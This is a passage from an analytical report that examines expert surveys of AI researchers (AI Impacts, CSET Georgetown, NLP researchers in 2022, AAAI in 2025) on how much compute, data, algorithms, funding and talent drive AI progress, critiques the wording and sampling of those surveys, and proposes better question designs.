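One part of the question halves the number of researchers and another halves a lab's yearly budget, so both reduce the amount of an input. The hardware and algorithms parts roughly halve the progress made, with hardware prices falling about half as far on a log scale and algorithmic insights coming half as often. The data part mixes the two approaches. It halves the effort put into "increasing the size and availability" of datasets, which would slow their growth, but its example is half as many datasets, which reduces the amount.

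Halving the amount of compute and halving its growth on a log scale are very different cuts when compute grows quickly. By OpenAI's count, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about 18 doublings. If labs had used half as much compute throughout, they would have lost one doubling and been 3.4 months behind at the pace of the time. If compute had grown half as far on a log scale, it would have grown about 550-fold, and labs would have lost nine doublings and ended up two and a half years behind. A respondent could describe both cases as "half" but should give a far higher number for the second, even with the same view of how much compute matters.

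In 2016 and 2022, the medians followed this division. They were 50% to 60% for the two cuts to growth and 25% to 40% for the two cuts to amounts. The median for data matched the one for funding in 2016 and the one for algorithms in 2022. The wording alone could therefore have produced much of the ranking. But it can't explain the 2023 results, because algorithms were then one of the two inputs with the least effect, even though that part of the question still described a cut to growth.

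The explanation also works better for compute than for researchers. The compute behind a model is a quantity at one point in time, but research accumulates. A field half as large for ten years does half as much work every year and could end the decade with half as many discoveries. On that view, halving the number of researchers is a mild cut only if researchers duplicate each other's work or if a smaller field would have found most of the important ideas anyway.

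The comparison between hardware and funding is simpler, because both affect how much compute a lab can buy. Halving funding halves that amount. In the hardware scenario, labs with unchanged spending end up with a quarter of the compute, which is equivalent to two halvings. In 2022, the median respondent thought that halving funding would have left 65% of the progress. If a second halving had the same proportional effect, 42% would remain, a loss of 58%. The median answer for hardware was a loss of 60%.

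This means hardware could have led funding by 25 points in 2022 even if respondents thought a halved budget and a doubled price equally harmful. The same calculation for 2016 gives 64%, well above the actual 50%. The calculation probably gives too high a figure in both years, because funding also pays for people, so halving it does damage that more expensive chips don't, and because the price gap in the hardware part opens gradually, reaching a factor of four only at the end. Some of hardware's lead in 2022 may therefore reflect a real belief that cheap computing was especially important.

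### The effect of the example answers

People who estimate a number tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the best-known experiment, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

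The examples in the halving question could have had a similar effect. The hardware part included an example of 75, while the only example for data, funding and algorithms was 20, so the gap is also 55 points. If anchoring were as strong here, it would add 20 points to the hardware answers. Of hardware's leads over the other three parts in 2016 and 2022, only the 25-point lead over funding in 2022 is larger than that.

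The real effect was probably smaller, because the hardware part also gave 20 as an example and respondents knew much more about AI than most people know about membership of the United Nations. The medians also don't follow the examples. Researcher effort had the second-highest example, 50, but the lowest median in both years, while algorithms had only the low example and a median of 50%. Anchoring may have shifted each median by several points, but it can't have produced the ranking by itself.

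Evidence from other survey questions is mixed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who had seen examples of unlikely events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others. AI Impacts says that one example was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and that this group had to answer in the form "1-in-X". The answer format may therefore have mattered as much as the examples. AI Impacts also notes that nobody seems to have observed such a large effect again.

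The 2023 ESPAI survey tested whether adding an example to a definition changed respondents' answers. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave a random group of respondents a definition with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups, 1,329 people in all, did not give significantly different answers. But the extra example contained no number, so the result shows little about the effect of including a number such as 75 or 20.

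Wording can clearly affect AI researchers' answers, since their forecasts of HLMI varied twofold with the phrasing of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

AI Impacts has published an anonymised dataset for 2022, which anyone could check for anchoring. If respondents copied the examples, 75 should be unusually common in the hardware part and 50 in the researcher part. But respondents who believe that progress is proportional to the computing a dollar buys would also answer 75, so a cluster there would be ambiguous. An experiment that gave different examples to random groups would separate the two explanations.

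### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The example of 75 also assumes that progress is proportional to compute, which is an unusual view. If it were, and compute grew fivefold a year, four fifths of all progress up to any date would have happened in the last year. Many people think of AI progress as steadier, with each doubling of compute bringing a similar improvement. On this view, the progress lost depends on the number of doublings lost. A lab with a constant budget would lose two of the 4.3 doublings that a 20-fold fall in price brings, or 46%. A respondent who had such a lab in mind and thought that compute explained all progress should therefore have answered 46.

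The leading labs increased their budgets. At 20-fold per decade, prices fall about 6-fold in six years, but compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The remaining factor of about 50,000 had to come from elsewhere, mainly from labs paying to use more chips. If prices had followed the slower path in the question, they would have fallen 2.6-fold over the same period. With the same spending, the labs would have lost 1.2 of the 18 doublings in compute, or about 7%.

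This result doesn't depend much on OpenAI's high estimate for AlphaGo Zero. By Epoch AI's count, the largest model before the summer of 2018 used about 18,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is 14 doublings, so the loss would be between 8% and 9%. Over the decade before the 2022 survey, the slower fall in prices would have removed two doublings. GPT-3 was already 19 doublings above AlexNet, so the loss would be about 10% at most.

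The answer therefore depends heavily on whose budget a respondent had in mind. The table shows the loss for labs whose spending grew at different rates over ten years.

| Growth in spending | Growth in compute if prices fall 20-fold | Growth in compute if prices fall 5-fold | Share of doublings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20-fold | 5-fold | 46% |
| 10-fold | 200-fold | 50-fold | 26% |
| 1,000-fold | 20,000-fold | 5,000-fold | 14% |
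| 30,000-fold | 600,000-fold | 150,000-fold | 10% |

Every row assumes that only compute matters. The medians of 50% and 60% are higher than all of these figures, so it is hard to interpret them as a sign that researchers discounted hardware. They would be a discount only for someone who thought progress was proportional to compute. The full loss would then be 75% whatever happened to spending, because labs end up with a quarter of the compute.

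The 2022 median is surprisingly high even without any assumption about compute. If every input had grown half as fast, AI would have taken the whole decade to make the progress it actually made in the first five years, and the progress of the second five would have been lost. Slowing hardware alone can't reduce progress more than slowing every input. An answer of 60% therefore implies that at least 60% of the decade's progress came in its second half, unless more expensive hardware would have slowed the other inputs to less than half their pace. Respondents may well have believed this. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022, 56% said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 18% said it had progressed faster in the first half. But a respondent who thought 70% of the progress came in the last five years and answered 60% would still be saying that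 slowing hardware alone would have reduced progress nearly as much as slowing every input.

The most convincing defense of the medians is that respondents were not thinking about the largest training runs. AI Impacts asked about progress "as you naturally conceive of it", and most of the work published at machine-learning conferences uses far less compute than a leading lab's biggest model. People in industry were also underrepresented, at least in 2023. For a university group whose budget barely grows, additional compute comes mainly from cheaper chips, so the first row of the table applies. An answer of 50% is then about right for someone who attributes nearly all progress to compute. Cheap computing also lets such groups try more ideas, so respondents may have included the loss of some algorithms that would not have been discovered without it.

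Labs might also have changed their spending in response to higher chip prices. This supports the medians only if they would have spent less, since spending more would make the loss even smaller than the table shows. Losing half of the 19 doublings between AlexNet and GPT-3 would mean that the largest runs were about 700 times smaller. Higher prices account for a factor of 4, so lower spending would have to account for the remaining factor of 180. Lohn and Musser's realistic estimate for the cost of GPT-3 was $4.6 million, so OpenAI would have had to spend about $25,000 on it instead. A fourfold difference in price would hardly cut spending that much directly. It is easier to imagine an indirect effect, in which weaker early results attracted less investment, so that each generation of models had a smaller budget than the one before.

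The last defence is that some abilities may appear only above a certain amount of compute, so losing two doublings could mean losing those abilities altogether. But a lab that keeps scaling makes up a fourfold shortfall in about seven months at the pace OpenAI measured, or ten months at fivefold growth a year. Under the imagined prices, such an ability would therefore have arrived less than a year late. That delay would remove half of a decade's progress only if half of the progress had come in the last ten months. Few people would have thought so in the summer of 2022, but it was more natural to believe in October 2023, since ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude models had all come out within the past year.

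AlexNet's success drew many people and much money into deep learning, but it did not depend on a threshold in computing that the imagined slowdown would have put out of reach. For the 2016 respondents, that slowdown began in 2006, and by 2012 computing would have cost about 2.3 times as much as it did. On hardware of the same total cost, training AlexNet would have taken nearly two weeks instead of five to six days, which would have slowed the experiments behind it.

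### A better question

A better version would describe the same kind of cut for every input, keep prices apart from spending, and ask for an answer in a unit that means the same thing to everyone. Dates are a good choice because they don't require respondents to decide what a percentage of progress is. The compute part could read:

> Imagine that from January 2016 to January 2026, the amount of compute that went into AI had grown only half as far on a log scale. For example, if it really grew 10,000-fold, it would have grown 100-fold instead. Assume that the number of researchers, the supply of data and the rate of new ideas were the same as in reality. In what month and year were the best real AI systems about as capable as the best systems in this scenario would have been in January 2026?

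An answer of January 2023 would mean a loss of three years. The parts on data, algorithms and the number of researchers would use the same wording, each supposing half as much growth on a log scale. Funding would get a separate question because it affects progress through the other inputs.

With this wording, survey researchers could compare the sum of the answers with an expected total. If every input had grown half as far, AI in January 2026 would have been about where it was in January 2021, a loss of five years. If the inputs contributed independently and at a steady rate, the separate losses would add up to five years, and each loss divided by five would be that input's share of the credit. A total well above five years would mean that respondents thought the inputs depended on each other. Researchers could also ask about a slowdown in all the inputs at once. Anyone whose answer was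 far from January 2021 would probably have misunderstood the question, and the old wording gave no way to detect this.

Prices would need a separate part with two versions, each given to a random half of the respondents. One group would assume that labs kept their actual budgets, and the other would assume that labs could adjust them. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how strongly researchers expect spending to respond to prices. No part should include an example answer unless the examples vary at random.

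In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had already avoided the problem with prices by asking about computational resources directly. But they asked about unlimited resources, and there is no equivalent amount of data or talent to compare with that.

The new wording would be harder to answer. Respondents would have to think on a log scale, remember how capable AI was in particular months, and imagine that ideas had come at the same rate with much less compute for experiments. Some would reject that last assumption. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud while they answer, which would show whether researchers can answer the new wording. To keep the results comparable with earlier years, it could give the old wording to a random half of the respondents and the new wording to the rest, as it did in 2023 with the question on safety research.

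## The 2022 Georgetown survey: compute in the past decade, the next decade and researchers' own projects

In the summer of 2022, while AI Impacts was collecting answers to its halving question, CSET asked AI researchers in the United States simpler questions. It asked how strongly they agreed that compute and four other factors had driven AI progress over the past decade, whether the same factors would drive it over the next, and what had mattered in their own projects. Compute ranked first of the five factors for the past decade and fourth for the next, and most respondents said they needed people more than compute.

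### Who answered

According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), CSET's mailing list began with 27,172 people who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at a US institution. Academics dominated that list, so CSET used LinkedIn to add 3,894 people from industry who had job titles such as machine-learning engineer or did technical work at one of 46 AI startups.

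CSET ran the main survey in June and July 2022, after three pilots in late spring. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses and used both. Of the people who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

If CSET wrote to everyone on its list, fewer than 2% replied, compared with 17% for the AI Impacts survey that summer. Micah Musser, who led the project, answered this criticism in a talk that CSET hosted in May 2023. He said that many of the addresses came from old papers and were probably dead. That is fair, but even if half were dead, the rate would still be below 4%. He also said that the number of responses matters much more than the rate. This is only partly right, because more responses reduce random error but don't help if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't. An email about computing resources might appeal most to people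 who are short of them, or to people who are tired of hearing about them, and nobody knows which group was larger.

Musser also said that the academic respondents were split about evenly between top-50 universities, those ranked 51 to 200, and lower-ranked ones. Gelles and colleagues' figures for this split count email domains, not people, and include the domains of people CSET had only invited, so they are better evidence of a broad mailing list than of a broad set of respondents. CSET also gathered 47 extra responses through personal networks and found that adding them left the core results unchanged, but 47 responses would have little effect on a result based on more than 500.

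### Five factors, two decades

The table shows the percentage of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress in the past decade or would do so in the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| More support for AI projects | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
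| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

With this many respondents, random error alone gives each figure a margin of about five points. Compute's lead for the past decade is much larger than that. Support, researchers and algorithms are effectively tied for the past decade, as are data, support and compute for the next. In the published table, "more researchers" has a lower figure than compute for the next decade, although Musser said in his talk that compute's was the lowest.

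Gelles and colleagues found statistically significant changes only for compute and algorithms. They used a test that assumes the two sets of answers came from different people, although the same people gave both. That usually makes a real change harder to detect, so the rise for support may be real too.

Respondents rated each factor separately, and could strongly agree with all five or with none. The figures for the past decade add up to 202%, so the average respondent strongly agreed with about two factors. CSET never asked for a main driver of progress, but some summaries describe the results as if it had. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, wrote that 59% of respondents thought computing power had primarily driven past progress and that only 40% expected it to be the main driver in future. Because the ratings were separate, respondents could expect more from algorithms in the next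 decade than in the past one without expecting any less from compute.

The table counts only strong agreement, so a respondent who moved from strong to mild agreement is no longer counted. The drop from 59% to 40% could come from as few as one respondent in five making that small move, so it doesn't show that most respondents expected compute to matter less. Gelles and colleagues claim only that most respondents thought compute's role would "stay the same or decrease".

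The drop was specific to compute. If respondents had been less willing to agree strongly with any statement about the future, all five figures should have fallen, but their total rose slightly, from 202% to 214%.

CSET's ranking for the past decade is close to the one from AI Impacts' halving question that summer. In both, compute or hardware came first, data next, and money and researchers further down. Algorithms, however, tied with data for second place in the AI Impacts survey but came last in CSET's, though by a trivial margin. The wording may explain this, since AI Impacts asked about halving the rate of new insights, which is a severe cut, whereas CSET only asked whether better algorithms had driven progress. CSET's result also fits the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which algorithms were one of the two inputs with the smallest effect.

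CSET's question also avoided the problem with chip prices, because "more compute" includes compute that labs got by spending more. But strong agreement, like a tick in the Müller and Bostrom poll, doesn't show how much of the progress a respondent credited to compute.

### What mattered in their own projects

CSET asked respondents to think of two projects from the previous five years, the one that had contributed most to their field and the one that had used the most compute. For 67%, these were the same project. But when respondents rated what had made their most significant project succeed, about 90% called "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data".

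The 38-point gap is partly due to the wording. Nearly all research takes specialised knowledge, while "large amounts" and "unique" are stricter terms. A project that would have been impossible without a moderate amount of compute doesn't clearly qualify as needing "large amounts". The question also let respondents credit their own skill for their best work, and most people would do so.

CSET's next question is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because respondents had to choose what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Hiring was the first choice for 52%, counting researchers together with programmers and engineers. About a fifth chose more or better compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data.

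CSET also asked how often in the past two years a lack of compute, data or available researchers had led respondents to reject, revise or abandon a project. They had rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or researchers. They had revised projects for lack of compute less often than for lack of data, but about as often as for lack of researchers. Still, 76% said they had at least sometimes revised a project because of a compute shortage, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Insufficient compute apparently led researchers to shrink or redesign their experiments more than it stopped them from starting.

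Compute did better when CSET asked which resources the government could usefully provide. Respondents could pick several, and 325 picked grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people like resources they can use flexibly, such as grants and compute. Researchers who would spend their own money on hiring first can still want free compute.

### How both sets of answers can be true

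A majority of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven the field forward, but only a fifth would have bought more compute first. These answers are compatible because one question was about progress across the field and the other was about respondents' own spending priorities.

The field's most prominent results differ from ordinary research projects. Musser noted in a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, that graphs of rapidly growing compute use mostly draw on one database of notable models. About 75% of the latest 25 models in it with known compute were language models, but far fewer than three quarters of AI researchers worked on language modelling. A robotics researcher could read about GPT-3 and conclude that compute had transformed AI, even if their own project most needed a good engineer.

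A resource can also contribute a lot in total even if a little more of it would add little. If a research group has enough machines for its one doctoral student, those machines may be essential to everything it publishes, but a second set would sit idle until a second student arrived. Many respondents were probably in a similar position, because universities often supply the hardware. Among academics, 82% used machines on their own premises, compared with 52% of industry researchers, and someone had usually already paid for those machines. Researchers whose project budgets cover salaries but not computing have an obvious reason to spend extra money on salaries.

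The third explanation is that researchers choose projects they can carry out. In the AIhub interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said the results had surprised them at first. They now think the main reason is that academics with little compute have already settled into subfields and projects that don't require much. One survey respondent described doing this deliberately and said there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" to choose from.

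*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) provides evidence from publications that is consistent with this. As the gap in compute between industry and universities widened, purely academic teams became less common in compute-intensive topics, especially foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks. Academics also increasingly used open models that industry had already trained.

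This third explanation weakens the conclusion that compute wasn't the main constraint. Researchers can reject a project only if they have seriously considered it. A professor who gave up on training large models in 2019 would have had no such project to reject in 2021, and would appear in the survey as someone compute had not held back. The survey measures how often compute limits researchers' current work, but it can't measure how much compute shaped their choice of that work, which could be the larger effect.

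CSET found that academics had spent significantly less than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but that the two groups had used about the same number of GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip used to train most AI models.) Gelles and colleagues prefer GPU-hours because more people could report them, and because academics often get discounts or use machines that are already paid for. But they acknowledge that academics may have had slower chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the A100, a data-centre chip, at about 310 trillion operations per second, and the RTX 3090, a desktop chip common in universities, at about 70 trillion. Two projects with the same number of GPU-hours could therefore differ about fourfold in compute.

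If the GPU-hours are roughly right, few of the industry respondents could have been training the leading models of the time. In that case, the survey compares academics with ordinary industry researchers and offers little evidence about the few companies that concern critics of the compute divide.

### The heaviest users worried most

Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the past two years. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade. Past compute use predicted this worry better than whether someone worked in academia or industry. The more GPU-hours a researcher's biggest project had used, the more worried they were, and academics who had used the most were the most worried.

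Heavy users of compute had also changed their plans more often than other respondents because they lacked it, and were more likely to consider compute an important factor in leaving academia. They agreed more strongly that compute had driven the past decade's progress and would drive the next decade's.

Many respondents were not heavy users of compute by the standards of leading labs. Gelles and colleagues had so few respondents at the top of the scale that they merged everyone above 50,000 GPU-hours into one group. At the A100's advertised speed, 50,000 GPU-hours is about 5.6 × 10²² operations, less than a fifth of what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. The top group could therefore include both someone who had trained a model of GPT-3's size and someone who had used a small fraction of that compute.

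Heavy users may be right about the importance of compute because they have seen what more of it does. But people who already believed in compute would have been more likely to choose work that uses a lot of it, and people who depend on a resource have an interest in calling it important. Musser offered two general explanations for why compute use varies so widely. Either everyone would use a lot if they could get it, or researchers sort themselves into areas where extra compute helps to different degrees. He thought the survey gave some support to the second, because if the first were true, the people with the least compute should have been the most eager for more.

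Giving every researcher the same access to compute could widen the gap in use if mostly heavy users took it up. Musser also speculated that academics with the most compute tend to work at elite institutions with connections in Washington. If so, policymakers would hear more about compute shortages than they would from a typical researcher.

### Researchers' preference for ingenuity

In a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote, CSET's report suggests that researchers' predictions of a shift from compute to algorithms may reflect their own interests. Researchers tend to find progress from adding compute less interesting and less valuable than progress from their own knowledge and creativity. The report calls the frequent success of compute over ingenuity a "bitter lesson" that the research community may not have fully absorbed.

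The phrase comes from Rich Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had been the most effective by a large margin. In the recurring pattern he described, researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps in the short term and is "personally satisfying to the researcher", but the gains level off, and eventually someone succeeds with a simpler approach that uses much more computation.

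His examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. He saw the same pattern in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation involves vanity, but also the short length of research projects. The compute available hardly changes during a project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more compute becomes available and the knowledge stops being an advantage. This could explain CSET's results quite well. Researchers can see in hindsight that compute mattered, but when they look ahead, they think of the problems they are working on now, which call for ideas.

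However, respondents who wanted to flatter their profession could also have credited better algorithms for progress in the past decade, and they put them last. This explanation therefore requires the extra assumption that the bias affected forecasts but not memories. That is possible, since people have more freedom to imagine the future as they would like it.

The phrase "better algorithms" also covers more than the kind of ingenuity Sutton criticised. He singled out search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computation, and both are algorithms. The Transformer was a better algorithm too, and it mattered mainly because it made such good use of additional compute. A respondent who accepted Sutton's argument could therefore have strongly agreed that both compute and algorithms would drive the next decade.

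If people who work on new algorithms account for most of the 22-point rise, self-interest becomes a more plausible explanation. CSET has published its questionnaire and analysis scripts, but the university's ethics rules for the project prevent it from releasing individual answers, so outsiders can't check this.

### A reasonable forecast in 2022

The other explanation is that respondents expected growth in compute to slow. Lohn and Musser had shown early in 2022 that the 2012 to 2018 growth rate would soon become unaffordable, and growth had already slowed. A respondent who knew this could expect compute to contribute less because labs would add it more slowly, even if each doubling remained as useful as before.

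In its summary of Lohn and Musser's work, CSET similarly expected researchers to move from the "brute-force" methods of the previous decade towards approaches for specific applications. It gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made great progress on an old biology problem without record amounts of compute. In his 2023 talk, Musser said that if compute could not keep growing so fast, AI progress would slow unless researchers found more efficient algorithms or more specialised models. Anyone who expected compute growth to slow but AI progress to continue would naturally expect more from algorithms.

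Some people at the leading labs seemed to agree. Gelles and colleagues cite a 2023 *Wired* article whose headline reports OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the age of giant AI models is already over. The article came out after the survey, but it shows that the view was not limited to academics with an interest in clever methods.

Growth in compute has slowed less than this reasoning implied. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures for language models since 2020, compute doubles about 23 times in a decade. It doubled 19 times between AlexNet and GPT-3, a period of a little under eight years. If the current rate lasts until 2032, compute will have grown by nearly as large a factor as in the decade that respondents were looking back on. That removes one of the better reasons to expect algorithms to overtake compute, though it doesn't alone settle whether they have since done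 so.

The forecast was reasonable even if it turned out wrong, because its arithmetic was sound for the old trend. It also explains why respondents rated algorithms so low for the past, which self-interest does not. Both the forecast and self-interest could have influenced respondents, and CSET could have distinguished them better by asking how much compute people expected labs to use in 2032. The forecast would not explain the ratings of respondents who expected growth to continue but still marked compute down.

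### Later surveys of access to compute

Smaller surveys about compute since 2022 suggest that universities are worse off than the Georgetown survey indicated. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions around the world, about 60% of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

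Khandelwal and colleagues also asked respondents to rate their satisfaction with their GPU access from 1 to 5, and 66% answered 3 or lower. A 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so this group includes people with fairly mild complaints. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch on large datasets, and those models were small, with under a billion parameters. Most respondents used their GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones. The researchers infer that most respondents would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware.

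The 50 respondents are not a representative sample, because they chose to answer a survey on compute that circulated on Twitter and academic Slack channels. Even if they were, the 66% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The result is also compatible with CSET's. Three quarters of CSET's respondents had revised projects for lack of compute, which is the sort of difficulty that a score of 3 describes. Khandelwal et al. didn't ask about data or colleagues, and the same people might have been even less satisfied with those.

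Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. Between September and December 2024, they asked 229 first authors what computing resources they had used, and compared the answers with data from thousands of papers. Accepted papers had used a median of four GPUs, the same number that Khandelwal and colleagues found, but a mean of 46, because a few projects used far more than the rest. Published figures may be too low, since for 46% of the 140 papers with both numbers, the first author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments that had been left out.

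Hao and colleagues found that the number of GPUs was only weakly related to how often other researchers cited a paper. The relationship was stronger when they measured compute in operations per second, and companies dominated the upper end of that scale. These findings are a further reason to doubt that GPU-hours capture the gap between industry and academia. They don't show that compute causes success, since well-equipped institutions also tend to have strong reputations and networks. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, states the same caution in its title.

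None of these later studies asked researchers to weigh compute against data and talent. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, a November 2026 article for the Computing Community Consortium, Allen and Taufer still rely on the 2024 survey of 50 academics to describe what a typical researcher can use. They contrast the survey's figure of four GPUs with industry's production of nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. They also propose new surveys, interviews or workshops to find out how unequal access affects research. Since CSET's questionnaire is public, a new survey could repeat its questions word for word to find out whether researchers still expect compute to matter less.

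## Surveys asking whether scaling up is enough: NLP researchers in 2022 and AAAI in 2025

In the same summer as the CSET survey, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, were asked whether existing methods, scaled up far enough, could solve every important problem in their field. Only 17% thought so. In a survey whose results the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither question was about how much compute had contributed to progress so far, so the results don't conflict with the high ratings that respondents to the CSET and AI Impacts surveys gave compute.

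### The 2022 survey of NLP researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. The team advertised it on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference in Dublin, and promised a $10 donation to charity for each response. Academics made up 73% of respondents. People in the United States made up 58%, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association.

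The scaling statement was that "established existing techniques", if researchers scaled them up with all the compute and data that might become available this century, would be enough to solve, for practical purposes, every important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option in between. The 17% agreement figure includes weak agreement and leaves out people who declined to take a side. Its margin of error is about four points.

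The statement allows for ample resources, but its other conditions are strict. One important problem that scaling could not solve was enough reason to disagree, and "established existing techniques" excludes any method not yet invented in 2022. A researcher who expected more compute to solve nearly all of the field's problems, but thought the last few would take another advance like the Transformer, should have disagreed.

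Michael and colleagues call the statement a strong version of Sutton's bitter lesson. It goes well beyond what Sutton argued, because he did not claim that researchers had already found all the methods they needed.

### Guessing what colleagues think

After each group of statements, respondents also guessed what share of qualified researchers would agree with each one. They chose from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses by counting each range as its midpoint. The idea of asking for guesses came from a survey of philosophers. Comparing the average guess with the actual share shows where researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. Such misjudgments may lead researchers to avoid a topic because they think their colleagues look down on it, or to argue at length for a view that most people already hold.

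The average guess for the scaling statement was 47%, which was 30 points too high. This was the largest gap for any statement in the survey.

Some of that gap comes from the method. People who have no idea tend to guess near the middle, which overstates support for any unpopular view. Respondents also guessed that 47% would agree that the main ethical problems of machine learning are problems of data quality and accuracy, but only 25% did.

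But a pull towards the middle can't explain the guesses about support for two rival views, because the correct answers were already in the middle. Half of respondents agreed that explicit representations of language structure, such as grammar, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions that experts design into a system before it learns from data. Respondents underestimated support for both views by between 12 and 19 points. So they did think that their colleagues had more faith in scale, and less in linguistics, than was the case.

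The respondents could also be unrepresentative of the field. But for the guesses to be right about the field, people who didn't respond would have to be nearly three times as likely as respondents to agree with the scaling statement. Response bias that large seems unlikely, even with a response rate of 5%.

Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most NLP researchers thought. They also warn that people may answer partly to signal where they stand relative to the prevailing view. If respondents believed that about half the field were scaling enthusiasts, some who were undecided may have disagreed to push back. The 17% could then be somewhat lower than the share who privately agreed.

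### What respondents thought was missing

About 83% of respondents disagreed with the scaling statement, but only half thought that explicit language structure would be necessary, so at least a third must have rejected the statement without believing such structure was needed. Some of them wanted other kinds of expert knowledge, and others may have expected better general-purpose learning methods.

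Michael and colleagues also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, with 33%, was "problem formulation and task design", meaning new ways of defining what a system should do. Respondents had expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular. This fits CSET's results, in which compute ranked first for the past decade but not for the next. In the same survey of NLP researchers, 72% agreed that their field focused too much on scaling up models. Someone could agree with that while thinking that scaling works very well, for instance because companies were already doing plenty of it.

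### The 2025 AAAI survey

AAAI is a scientific society for AI researchers. Its president at the time, Francesca Rossi of IBM, assembled a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 on a report covering 17 topics. To add the views of the wider membership, AAAI (2025) ran a survey, which 475 people answered. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Rossi's introduction to the report doesn't give the number of people invited, so the response rate can't be calculated from it.

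Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up" current AI approaches would lead to AGI. This figure combines two quite different answers. Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI could fairly call it unlikely and still think the possibility deserves enormous investment.

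News outlets reported this figure as a share of all 475 respondents, which is probably wrong because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment). In the chapter on ethics and safety, percentages such as 49.38% and 71.88% match a base of 160 respondents, about a third of the total. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 79% of the survey's respondents thought perceptions of AI didn't match reality, but according to AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, only 36% of respondents answered the questions on that topic.

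If the AGI questions were about as popular as the others, between 150 and 260 people answered them. The margin of error would be five to seven points, too small to cast doubt on the majority. Self-selection is a bigger concern, as it was in CSET's survey, because people who opt into questions about AGI may have unusual views on it.

AAAI asked respondents who chose the topic of reasoning for the minimum share of symbolic AI, meaning systems based on explicit rules and logic, that human-level reasoning would require. Of these respondents, 61.8% put it at half or more, suggesting that they too doubted scaling up would be enough. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Sutton responds that the bitter lesson still applies and that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake.

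Doubt about scaling was 83% in the 2022 survey and 76% in the 2025 survey, but these figures are barely comparable because the surveys covered different populations, asked about different goals and used different answer scales.

### Why the largest driver may not be enough

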